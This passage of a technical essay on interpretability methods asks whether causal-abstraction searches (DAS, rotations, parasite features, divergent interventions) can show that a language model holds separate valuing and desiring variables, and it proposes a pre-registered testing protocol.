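A restriction to linear maps can also take several forms. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in what representations they treat as the same. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), feature directions are rarely at exact right angles, which is a reason to allow linear maps other than rotations. But on the addition task where rotations could not isolate the carry in Llama 3.1, a slightly richer linear map succeeded, apparently spuriously. Sutter and colleagues found that even a rotation's IIA sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the rotation had learned some of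 the task itself.

The main objection to the restriction, which Sutter and colleagues raise, is that it assumes an answer about how networks encode information when the test should establish that answer. The objection is strongest when a search fails, because the network might hold V and D in a form that the restriction excludes. It is weaker when a search succeeds, because a search limited to rotations could easily have failed. The restriction is also impartial between the rival models, because if a network stored V and E along separate directions, rotations would favour the recoded rival over the two-system model. Any conclusion must still be conditional on the variables having a linear form.

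### Trading accuracy against complexity

Researchers who don't want to assume linearity could allow every map but give less credit to complicated ones. Interpretability researchers had the same debate about probes and never settled it. The concern was that a powerful enough probe can memorise the right labels whatever the network represents. Sutter and colleagues list several proposed remedies. One is a control task, in which the researcher gives words arbitrary labels and checks how well the same kind of probe learns them. Another is to measure description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help. A probe's complexity adds to this total, so a more complicated probe scores better only if it saves more bits than it adds. A third is to report accuracy at every level of complexity.

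Some cases don't need a settlement. When Sutter and colleagues tested a network for the mechanism they had built in and for an equivalent one, RevNets fitted both but a rotation fitted only the right one. The right model therefore wins however small the penalty on RevNets is. But suppose the scores for V and D came out like this:

| High-level model | Rotation | Flexible map, before any penalty |
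|---|---|---|
| Two-system | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Rival | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If we use the better of each model's two scores, the rival wins when the penalty is below 0.15 and the two-system model wins when it is above. The data don't determine what the penalty should be.

Nobody has a good measure of a map's complexity, which is one obstacle to agreeing on a penalty. Counting weights doesn't work because it can rate a nonlinear map as simpler than a rotation. For a 4,096-number hidden state, a RevNet step that passes one half of the state through 64 units to change the other half needs about 262,000 weights, while a rotation needs 16.8 million.

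Description length puts accuracy and complexity in the same unit, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because which map it favors can depend on how many swaps the researcher runs. If a flexible map takes a million more bits to describe than a rotation and saves a tenth of a bit on every swap, its total is longer over a million swaps but shorter over a hundred million. Pairing 10,000 wordings is enough to produce a hundred million swaps.

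Varying the complexity of the alignment map can still be informative when comparing networks. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, one- and two-layer RevNets, unlike eight-layer ones, reached perfect scores only as the model's training went on, so training had made the variable easier to extract. A researcher could look for the same change in V and D by running the search on saved copies of a network from different stages of training. For rival causal models of one finished network, it is safest to publish the scores at every level of map complexity and to prefer a model only if it does at least as well as its rivals at each level.

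### Testing the map on new choices

Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a map that gives control is about as much as we could ask for if we wanted to explain one fixed set of behaviours in one system at one moment. But we almost never want only that, because the tasks we care about are open-ended, and we want to use a small sample of what a system does to learn what it will do in other situations, including after further training.

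Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes have the same relation, matching or not matching, as two faces. If we explain this by saying that the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to manage with arrows in place of faces, because the child only has to feed "up" and "down" into an existing procedure. If the child fails, we conclude that whatever represents sameness in the child does so only within a limited domain. Likewise, new inputs to a network should produce the right values in the states a map picks out if those states are native to the way the network works, but there is little reason to expect this if they are foreign to it.

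Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether causal variables can help predict which of a model's answers will be correct. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including the price task on which Wu and colleagues had tested Alpaca. They located each task's variables with DAS on ordinary prompts, then tested the predictions on prompts altered in ten ways that should not have changed the right answer, such as by adding typos or changing the currency.

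Their best method, counterfactual simulation, copies a variable's state from the new prompt into runs on old prompts that the network is known to answer correctly. If the network then gives the answers that the high-level model predicts, the new prompt has probably produced a valid value for the variable, and the network's answer to that prompt is probably right. The researchers scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

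Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten altered settings and scored 13.84% higher on average than earlier methods. When the currency changed, it scored 0.856. The model's own confidence reached at most 0.631, and a probe trained on the last token of the prompt reached 0.627. However, the simulation's score depended on how it was implemented, since a version that used only the probabilities of the first few tokens scored 0.624.

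States with a high IIA usually predicted well, but some in early layers predicted poorly on altered prompts. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model computes these states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A state that merely copies w from the prompt would probably behave the same way. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two candidate locations have similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that predicts better.

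This is good evidence that real causal variables help with prediction. It is weaker evidence that false ones don't help, because Huang and colleagues used high-level models that earlier work had already supported and never tried a wrong model with a high IIA. This omission matters for the recoded rival, because if a network's V and E work properly in every domain, so does V × E, and a flexible map that computes V × E will generalise perfectly. Testing generalisation excludes maps that work like look-up tables, but not a systematic recoding. The linear restriction excludes this recoding but is weak against accidents of the training prompts, so it is better to use both.

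For V and D, the researcher could fit the rotation on choices about leisure, freeze it along with the layer and block sizes, and test it on choices about food, money and work. Swaps should also cross domains. If V records whether the first-mentioned option is better, copying V from a prompt about salad and cake should change the verdict about the walk in the predicted way. The order of the options has to vary in the fitting prompts. If the walk always came first, "the first option is better" and "the walk is better" would always be true or false together, and the researcher would discover the difference only when the test failed.

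The researcher should hold out some questions as well as some domains. The rotation is fitted to verdicts and choices, so a fair test would use a different question, such as which option the network would recommend to a friend in the same situation. The researcher has to state in advance what the two-system model predicts here, presumably that the recommendation follows V.

A version of counterfactual simulation would be an even harder test. On some prompts in the new domain, the network will name the salad but pick the cake. The researcher predicts these mismatches by copying V and D from each new prompt into walk prompts on which the network is reliable, then inferring their values from the results. These predictions should be more accurate than those of an ordinary probe trained on mismatches in the leisure domain.

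If the map fails in a new domain, V may represent something narrower than valuing, such as whether exercise is a good idea, or it may be general but have a direction that moves. The title of a 2026 paper, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, suggests the second can happen. Refitting the rotation in the new domain would help distinguish these cases. If the refitted rotation works there, but values taken with one rotation don't work when inserted with the other, the network has a separate V for each domain or stores one V in different places.

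### Controls with a known answer

The simplest control is to run the whole search on a copy of the network with random weights. This control showed that the RevNets could find a match even in a random network, but it can be too lenient. A trained language model has many established directions that push its answer towards the walk or towards television, while an untrained one has none. A false match that uses these directions could appear only in the trained network, and the control would miss it.

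Shuffled labels test the trained network itself, but the method of shuffling matters. If every swap gets its own random target, no map can do better than chance on held-out pairs, so a low score is guaranteed and uninformative. A better control assigns each description of a goal and a route an arbitrary value of w and keeps that value in every pair where the description appears. A map that memorises descriptions will then do well on held-out pairs, so the researcher can see how much it memorises. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers have already adapted control tasks from probes to causal abstraction.

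A third control tests whether the method can make a real feature control an output it should not affect. *Parasite Features* trained maps to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, which should not happen in any competent English model. The equivalent here is to search for a variable that encodes the agent's name, Anna or Ben, and determines the verdict, even though the name should have no effect on it. If a rotation can make the name control the verdict about as well as w does, the score for w is not evidence of a valuing variable.

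These controls can all show that a positive result is uninformative. To test whether the search can distinguish the two-system model from its rivals, researchers also need networks that they know implement one or the other. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how to make them. The method, interchange intervention training, is DAS in reverse. The researcher chooses which neurons will hold each variable, makes the swaps, and trains the network's weights until its outputs match the high-level model's predictions. If the loss reaches zero over all pairs of inputs, the high-level model is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network.

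Training on behaviour alone doesn't ensure that a network implements the high-level model. When Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on extra examples built from the high-level model, its answers about pairs of sentences became perfect, but its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed very low. With interchange intervention training, and the variable placed in the sixth layer or later, its accuracy on the task and its IIA were both close to 100%.

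However, the structure may not extend beyond the training inputs. In another experiment, an image network received four handwritten digits. The first digit indicated which of the other three to report. The test images put digits in positions where those digits had never been the answer during training.

| Training method | IIA, training images | IIA, test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.8% | 20.6% |
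| Interchange intervention training | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| The same, without swaps between positions | 99.5% | 16.9% |

The network in the last row had an almost perfect structure on one set of images but very little of it on the other. Anyone who builds a reference network with V and D should therefore check its structure in the new domains that the real test will use.

A network trained to match the merged model is an unreliable negative example, because the training ensures only that swapping M as a whole works. The network may still keep V and D apart inside M, and a search that finds them would be right. A better negative example is a network trained to hold V and E and to respond to swaps of each as the recoded rival predicts. The same method can produce verdict-only and chain networks. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, uses a stricter version of this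 training that also stops the rest of the network from affecting the output. Without that restriction, a reference network might have a second, unplanned mechanism that the search could find.

### A protocol fixed in advance

Researchers should choose the layer, the block sizes, the rival models and the passing score before seeing the results, because someone who chooses them afterward can make many networks pass. The thresholds have to separate the scores in the table, which gives the percentage of correct outputs for networks that follow each model exactly. It has separate columns for pairs on which the two-system model predicts a change and pairs on which it predicts none.

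| Network | V swapped, change | V swapped, no change | D swapped, change | D swapped, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-system | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Verdict-only | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chain | 100 | 100 | 75 | 58 |
| Merged, with inseparable parts | 75 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Recoded (E swapped as D) | 50 | 100 | 50 | 83 |

Every rival scores 58% or less in at least one column, although a trained rotation could raise these figures somewhat. It is therefore sensible to judge a network by its worst column. A threshold of 80% would be well above the rivals' worst scores, and real language models could still reach it, since DAS scored 84–100% for the position variable in the multiple-choice benchmark.

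The full procedure could go as follows:

1. Write down the two-system model, its rivals and their predictions for every swap. Fix the layers and tokens to search, the block sizes, the number of restarts and the definition of each variable. Allow only rotations.
2. Discard wordings on which the network doesn't give the answers in the original table of eight prompts, and report how many are left. If fewer than half survive, stop, because the network doesn't behave like the two-system model often enough to be worth testing.
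3. Run the search on 30 reference networks of each kind. At least 27 of the two-system networks should pass and none of the others. If none of 30 rivals passes, the false-positive rate for networks of that kind is below 10% with 95% confidence.
4. Fit the rotation on leisure choices, use food choices to pick the best layer, and then freeze everything. Run the final test once, on money and work.
5. Require at least 80% in the worst column in both final domains, for prompts with k = 0 and k = 1 separately wherever the two-system model predicts a change. Report every restart, not just the best one.
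6. Repeat the search with random weights, with arbitrary values of w, and with the agent's name in place of w. On pairs where the output should change, the real variables should beat each control by at least 30 points. The price models that Wu and colleagues accepted beat a random rotation by about 35.
7. Give each rival the same search with the same budget. If the recoded, chain or verdict-only model also reaches 80% in its own worst column, the result is undecided. A high score for the merged model doesn't count against separate variables.

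Other thresholds would be defensible. If step 3 shows that 80% is too strict or too lenient, the researcher can change it before running the search on the network in question.

Training the reference networks takes the most compute, since 30 each of the two-system, verdict-only, chain and recoded networks require 120 training runs. That is manageable with small transformers, but a threshold that works for them may not suit a large language model with much bigger hidden states. The alternative is to fine-tune copies of the language model itself. These would be closer to the real case, but fine-tuning might encode V and D more cleanly than training on ordinary text would, making the search look more sensitive than it is.

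## False positives that remain with simple alignment maps

Restricting the search to linear maps stops it from building look-up tables, but a linear map can still connect parts of a network that are normally separate. *Parasite Features* calls the result a parasite feature. The map takes information from one direction in the hidden state and uses it to push the state along another. A swap then changes the output as the high-level model predicts, even though the two directions aren't linked when the network runs normally.

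### How a map joins two directions

An English language model writes "the key is" but "the keys are", so some direction in its hidden states probably controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose we add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones but has no outgoing connections, so the model's outputs stay the same on every input. An alignment map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Replacing the combination's value for "the man next to the counter" with its value for "the woman next to the counter" can then change the next word from "is" to "are", which would wrongly suggest that the model uses plural verbs for women.

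Real networks don't need the extra neuron, because their hidden states already separate inputs by many properties that don't affect the output in question. A direction is discriminative if all the states with some property lie beyond a threshold δ_d on one side and all the others lie beyond −δ_d on the other. A direction is steering if the network gives one answer whenever the state is beyond δ_s along it, and the other answer whenever it is beyond −δ_s. In a genuine feature, a single direction can be both discriminative and steering, whereas a parasite feature combines a discriminative direction with a causally unrelated steering direction.

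Linear maps can join them because of what a swap does. If the variable has one coordinate, the state after a swap is

h′ = h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w

Here r is the direction that determines the coordinate's value, and w is the direction in which the swap moves the state. With a rotation, r and w must be the same. With other invertible linear maps, they can differ as long as r · w = 1, so r can be a discriminative direction while w points partly along a steering direction.

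For example, let the hidden state be (g, c), where g is 1 or −1 depending on a property the network ignores, and c is −1 on every prompt. The network answers yes if c is above 0.5 and no if c is below −0.5. The base is (−1, −1) and the source is (1, −1). A swap that reads along r = (1, 0) and writes along w = (1, 1) gives (1, 1), so the answer flips to yes. A rotation that uses the direction halfway between g and c gives (0, 0), where c is still below the 0.5 needed for yes. But if g were 2 or −2, the same rotation would give (0, 1), and the answer would flip.

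The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives conditions under which a suitable linear map must exist. Let m be how far a swap moves the state along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. Swaps between inputs that differ in the property have to cross the threshold from any starting point, and swaps between inputs that share it must not cross at all:

2δ_d × m > max + δ_s
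spread × m < gap

"Max" is the farthest any ordinary state lies along the steering direction, "gap" is the smallest distance between an ordinary state and the steering threshold, and "spread" is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between inputs that share the property. Some m satisfies both inequalities if

gap / spread > (max + δ_s) / 2δ_d

The two directions must not be parallel, but they can be at right angles and concern unrelated things. The proof also assumes that the network's ordinary answers already fit the high-level model.

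The version for rotations is stricter because a rotation offers no choice of m. It requires δ_d to be larger than max + δ_s, which is why the rotation in the example worked with g = 2 but not with g = 1. The spreads along the discriminative and steering directions must also add up to less than twice the gap. A property that the network represents very strongly is therefore the most likely to produce a parasite under a rotation.

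### Gender and verbs, carries and sums

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated the hidden state and could then stretch the plane of the first two coordinates, which added three adjustable numbers.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained maps on Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter language model, to make feminine subjects take plural verbs. All the subjects were singular, so the correct verb was always singular. They trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 others. The richer map strongly shifted the model towards the predicted verbs in many layers. The rotation also had some effect, but a less consistent one.

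Results from two other models suggest that rotations aren't safe to rely on. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, rotations multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 8, compared with 17 for the richer maps. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12. The researchers leave open whether the GPT-2 rotations found parasites, but they probably did, since English verbs don't agree with gender.

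The second experiment returned to the carry in two-digit addition, which a researcher might expect a network to represent. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these sums right. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had done poorly on this task in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, but the richer map succeeded.

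The researchers then trained the map to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10. The swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time for every amount, including the original 10. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds 7, so the success with 10 is very weak evidence that the map found the model's own carry variable. The model may still have a carry variable, perhaps in a non-linear form.

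### A valuing variable that isn't there

A language model learns to predict what people write, so it very likely encodes whether people would call an option good. It must also have activation directions that shift its choice. If an alignment map combines the two, the network will pass the test for having a valuing variable that drives its choices, even though those choices may have nothing to do with what it represents as good.

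The closest published case is another experiment in *Parasite Features*. Llama 3.1 8B classified the overall sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. The answer should depend on the adjectives, but a trained map made it depend on whether the subject was entertainment or food. On words held out of training, swaps between the two topics multiplied the odds of the predicted answer by about 37. Swaps within a topic, which should have had no effect, also shifted the odds, so this parasite was less clean than the carry.

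On the walk prompts, a parasite can raise the score of the verdict-only network, in which V affects the verdict but not the choice. Suppose the map adds a fixed push to each swap of V, moving the choice towards whichever option the source rates as good. The push gives the right choice whenever k = 1, and it raises the score from 48 out of 64 to 56, or 88%. But when k = 0, the choice should follow D, and the push overrides D. On the 16 pairs where k = 0 in the base and the verdict should change, the network gives the right pair of answers only eight times. Scoring k = 0 and k = 1 separately reveals this failure.

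A push at an earlier stage could escape detection. In the verdict-only network, w reaches the choice by a separate route, and some state u must carry it there before k takes effect. On every ordinary run, u agrees with g, the state behind the verdict. A single direction halfway between g and u therefore captures both, and a swap along it replaces both. If g and u are at right angles, a plain rotation can make this swap and score 64 out of 64.

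u also carries w, so this isn't strictly a parasite feature. The two-system model is even true of the network in a coarse sense, if g and u are merged into one V. But it would be wrong to conclude that the state that produces the verdict also affects the choice. The researcher can check by searching for a direction that changes only the verdict and another that changes the choice only when k = 1. If both searches succeed, and neither direction is itself a parasite, the network probably holds w twice.

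Calling something a parasite requires a reason to think its two directions are unrelated. *Parasite Features* gives two reasons, either of which is sufficient: the directions concern separate matters in the data, as gender and verb number do, or moving the state along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the boundary set by the steering direction. We can't use the first reason for valuing, because we are trying to find out whether a network's judgments affect its choices, so the case has to rest on the network's internals.

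### Checking for a parasite

As one diagnostic, *Parasite Features* plots how the output changes when hidden states are moved to points across the plane learned by each two-coordinate map. For both gender and the carry, the ordinary prompts fell into two clusters along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other, so moving between the clusters made no difference. In a comparison map of the same kind, trained on real agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs, each cluster lay inside the region that produced its own verb form.

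The researcher should draw the plot for V separately for the verdict and the choice, and for k = 0 and k = 1. If V is genuine, prompts with w = 1 should already lie where the verdict is the walk and, when k = 1, where the choice is also the walk. When k = 0, moving along V should not change the choice. The verdict-only network with two copies of w would also pass this inspection, because its combined direction separates the prompts and steers both outputs.

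The plot also shows whether the discriminative and steering directions coincide. They need not match exactly, since later layers may respond to several directions at once, but right angles between them are a bad sign. Researchers can also usefully compare them with a direction that later parts of the network are known to use. They can estimate one from the gradient, which gives the change to the hidden state that would most affect a later component.

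Ablation tests whether a network's output depends on the subspace that the alignment map found. The researchers removed the two-dimensional carry subspace from Llama's hidden state and had the model finish its sums. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces of the same size. Of sums with random final digits, 45% need a carry, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the subspace held the only carry signal. The researchers couldn't run the same check for gender because the model doesn't make verbs agree with gender even before ablation.

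Ablating V should damage the verdict for any k, but the choice only when k = 1. If choices with k = 1 survive the ablation, the swaps were probably changing them through a route the network doesn't normally use. But language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, and a second copy of w would have the same effect, so a small drop is strong evidence of a parasite but not proof. Replacing V's coordinates with their average over the prompts is better than replacing them with zero, which may not be a value they ever take.

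### An earlier argument about illusions

Three years before, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a narrower version of the problem. They combined a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but cannot affect the output, with a dormant one, which could affect the output but stays constant on ordinary inputs. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

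h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
output = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal goes through h₃. But suppose we swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped h₃.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model has to name the person who receives something. Earlier work had traced how the model passes on the position of the repeated name and found no significant contribution from the small sub-network, or MLP, in layer 8. That MLP has 3,072 internal numbers but writes only 768 to the hidden state, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction inside the MLP and another in the hidden state after the layer, then repeated each swap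 without the disconnected part. In the hidden state, the disconnected part is the one that three important later attention heads don't respond to. The percentages show how much the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell, measured in log-odds. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that it reverses on average.

| Swap | Inside the MLP | Hidden state after the layer |
|---|---|---|
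| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that has no effect by itself, and replacing the MLP's whole internal state slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the hidden state lost little of its effect when the equivalent part was removed. Its cosine similarity with the gradient direction for the attention heads that use the information was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the hidden state that all later layers share, and checking results with evidence beyond their effect on the output.

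Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part, since the states that inputs produce can vary along directions that later components ignore. In the three-unit network, the part of h₃ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part alone gives an output of 1.8, which is only 20% of the full effect, so the test would reject the direction that carries the signal.

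The same calculation for the supposed illusion gives an output of 2.6, or 40% of the effect, so the wrong direction does better than the right one. These figures leave the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' code did, both directions keep their full effect. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss for h₃, but it removes the loss. With or without rescaling, the test cannot separate the two directions in this network.

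The reply also disputed the evidence from GPT-2. The swaps inside the MLP changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any structure. They noted that a swap can halve the log-odds without changing any answer, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. In their own runs, DAS reached an IIA of about 70% in the hidden state and 4% inside the MLP. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

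In a second example from Makelov and colleagues, a swap made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues objected that each direction had been trained on a single pair of facts. Each direction therefore matched a trivial high-level model that always returns the source's answer, and probably wouldn't work on any other fact.

Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part doesn't make a direction false, and a researcher who required a high IIA would have rejected the MLP direction. But Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, which is good evidence that the method can produce an effect from something the network never learned. The carry experiment later produced such an effect with a high success rate, so requiring a high IIA is no longer an adequate answer. Parasite features are a problem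 whether or not a disconnected part makes a direction false, because the network can use their discriminative direction for something else.

One disagreement is harder to settle by experiment. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the name's position and normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely, while Wu and colleagues would regard such a finding as interesting latent structure. But a valuing pathway that always cancels out would not be a source of motivation in Watson's sense, because it never moves the agent unless someone intervenes on it.

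### States the network never enters

The dormant direction in the three-unit network is 0 on every input, so a swap that sets it to 2 creates a state the network never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such states divergent in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Divergent states can occur even when each swapped value comes from a real run, because the network may never produce those values together.

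Some divergence is harmless. Later layers may ignore the direction in which the state is unusual, or respond to only part of it. Suppose the network uses only the sign of V, and V is 2 when D is high and 1 when D is low. A swap could produce V = 1 with a high D, which never occurs naturally, but the output would be the same as for V = 2. This would not undermine the claim that V lies along that direction, though it might undermine a claim about precisely how the next layer processes it. Grant and colleagues stress that whether divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

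Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. For example, in a network where V and D have always been equal, one unit might compute V − D and output 0 if the result is negative. On ordinary inputs, this unit always outputs 0. If we swap V = 1 into a base where both variables are 0, the unit outputs 1 for the first time. If its connections happen to favour the walk, the choice will change, and the test will record that valuing moved the agent.

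The prompts a researcher tries may also fail to reveal the effect. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which an intervention produced the intended class as long as a number representing the context was below 0.75. Above 0.75, the intervention produced a third class, which never appeared for values below 1 without the intervention. A test that used only values below 0.75 would have missed this.

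They measured divergence by comparing the set of states after an intervention with a set of natural states. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. The baseline was the distance between two sets of natural states. They also used the distance to the nearest natural state, and the error in reconstructing a state from its natural neighbours. Three common methods, including Boundless DAS on Alpaca's price task, produced more divergence than the baseline.

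Their proposed remedy adds a penalty when training the alignment map. For each swap, the researcher collects natural states that have the variable values the swap is supposed to produce, and averages them to get a target h\*. The penalty is

½‖h′ − h\*‖² − ½ cos(h′, h\*)

The penalty is smallest when the swapped state is close to the target and points in the same direction. On the price task, giving the penalty a small weight reduced divergence without lowering IIA.

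Grant and colleagues also tested applying the penalty only to the coordinates assigned to the variables. They used artificial hidden states with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. Training on the penalty alone, instead of on the outputs, reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with an IIA of 99.9% compared with 99.7% for training on the outputs. The maps also worked better on groups of classes they had not seen. Across 30 trained maps, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on new classes. These results are encouraging, but the setting was very simple, and the penalty doesn't distinguish harmless from harmful divergence. A hidden pathway can also be active when the distance is small. Parasites can be especially hard to detect this way, because other inputs may activate their steering direction all the time.

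### When V and D nearly always agree

Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between states a network naturally enters always produces another such state only if every combination of the coordinates' values already occurs naturally. Suppose V and D are each 0 or 1 but always agree, so the network naturally enters only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Swapping V alone between them gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), so every swap of V alone that changes its value creates an unfamiliar state.

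The problem shrinks only gradually as V and D agree less. Suppose the strengths of V and D have the same average and spread across ordinary text, with correlation r. Replacing V with its value from an unrelated prompt then multiplies the typical difference between V and D by 1/√(1 − r), which is about 3 when r is 0.9 and 10 when r is 0.99.

Conflict prompts help because they make the network process disagreements without any intervention. They also supply the targets for the penalty, which requires natural examples of every combination of V and D. On the price task, suitable examples were so rare that Grant and colleagues had to generate one for each swap.

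But a conflict prompt may also put the network into a state that a swap doesn't reproduce. A prompt about someone who should rest but longs to join their friends could activate a separate temptation signal, which later layers might use to select between V and D. If we swap V into a prompt without conflict, V and D will then conflict, but the signal will be missing. The researcher should therefore compare each kind of swapped state with the states from real prompts that have the same w, l and k, using the distance between the states from two sets of such prompts as the baseline. The outputs should also match, including on questions not used to train the map.

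This comparison is possible only if the network separates V from D on conflict prompts. It might instead resolve the conflict while processing the description, so that V always equals D in its states by the last token before the question. A swap there could still produce the predicted verdict and choice, but it would show how the network behaves in a condition it never enters without intervention.

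## Whether two separable variables amount to two systems

Suppose a language model passes the whole protocol: the swaps work in new domains, the rival models fail, and the checks turn up no parasite features. Someone might then argue as follows:

1. Swapping V alone, D alone and both together changes the verdict and the choice as the two-system model predicts.
2. The network therefore has two variables where a one-system model has one.
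3. A separate system produces each variable.
4. One of these systems is the network's valuing, and the other is its desiring.

Every step after the first goes beyond what the swaps show.

### What the merged model leaves out

The merged model fits every network that the two-system model fits. If M has all the coordinates of V and D, swapping M is the same as swapping V and D together, so no evidence for the two-system model can count against M.

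In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and used DAS to search each layer for various partial sums. One of their high-level models had a single inner variable for the whole sum. It scored perfectly at every layer, including the early ones, where the network still held the three numbers separately. They call it the trivial model, since a swap that carries over everything relevant to the answer will always carry over the answer.

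The evidence for two variables must therefore come from swaps that M cannot represent, in which V and D come from different prompts. If nearly all of those swaps succeed and the coordinates are legitimate, the inference to two variables is good.

That condition matters more for V and D than for M. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) studied which changes of coordinates leave a high-level model intact when each of its variables has its own block. Recoding the contents of a block always leaves the model intact, and so does moving coordinates around if the researcher keeps track of them. Any other change breaks at least one possible high-level model.

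Their example of a harmful change is essentially the recoding that turns V and D into V and E. After this recoding, D no longer has its own location, but M remains intact because it includes both variables. The claim that the network has separate V and D variables depends on allowing only rotations, while the claim that it has M does not.

We can also divide the variables further. Suppose a walk could attract the agent because friends are waiting or because there is a café on the route. A researcher might find a variable for each attraction and swap them separately. We would conclude only that the network had two desires, not that it had two motivational systems. The *RAVEL* experiments could separate a city's language from its continent in Llama2-7B, but these are two facts about a city, not two systems. The number of separable variables depends on how finely the researcher divides the model,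 so we can't use it to count systems.

### When several models pass

Even at a fixed level of detail, more than one model may pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often this happens in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested two algorithms for it:

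- Check whether at least one input is 1 and whether at least one is 0. Answer 1 if both are true.
- Check for the pattern (0, 1) and for the pattern (1, 0). Answer 1 if either is present.

The checks in the first algorithm give the same results for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and those in the second give the same results for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each algorithm distinguishes the pair that the other does not, so neither is a coarser version of the other. Yet both reached an IIA of 100% in the same network. In total, 159 ways of pairing their variables with neurons gave a perfect score.

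Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, looking first for circuits (parts of the network that compute XOR on their own) and then for the logic gates each neuron in a circuit could be computing. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 536 consistent readings, or ways of assigning gates, per circuit. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect pairings per network rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect pairing, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out.

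In these experiments, Méloux and colleagues paired variables with whole neurons, without rotation. Since a rotation can reproduce any such pairing, limiting DAS to rotations cannot guarantee a unique answer. The two-system model and the recoded rival might both score perfectly in one network. The protocol therefore treats a result as undecided when a rival also passes, however well the two-system model does.

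The counts do exaggerate the difficulty. Only different algorithms are a problem here, but the same algorithm in two places is also counted as two incompatible explanations. In a transformer, V might stay in the hidden state for several layers, and a researcher who found it in two of them would be right both times.

The XOR task also puts few constraints on an explanation, since it has only four possible input combinations and a single output. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly with up to four gates. Recording both the verdict and the choice probably helps in the same way, and a third question, such as what the network would recommend to a friend, might help further. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently from their small networks, but think anyone who expects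 the problem to disappear should explain why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

They also consider giving up on uniqueness and accepting any explanation that predicts and controls behaviour. That would suit an engineer who only wants to steer a network's choices, but not someone who wants to know whether its judgments ever move it to act.

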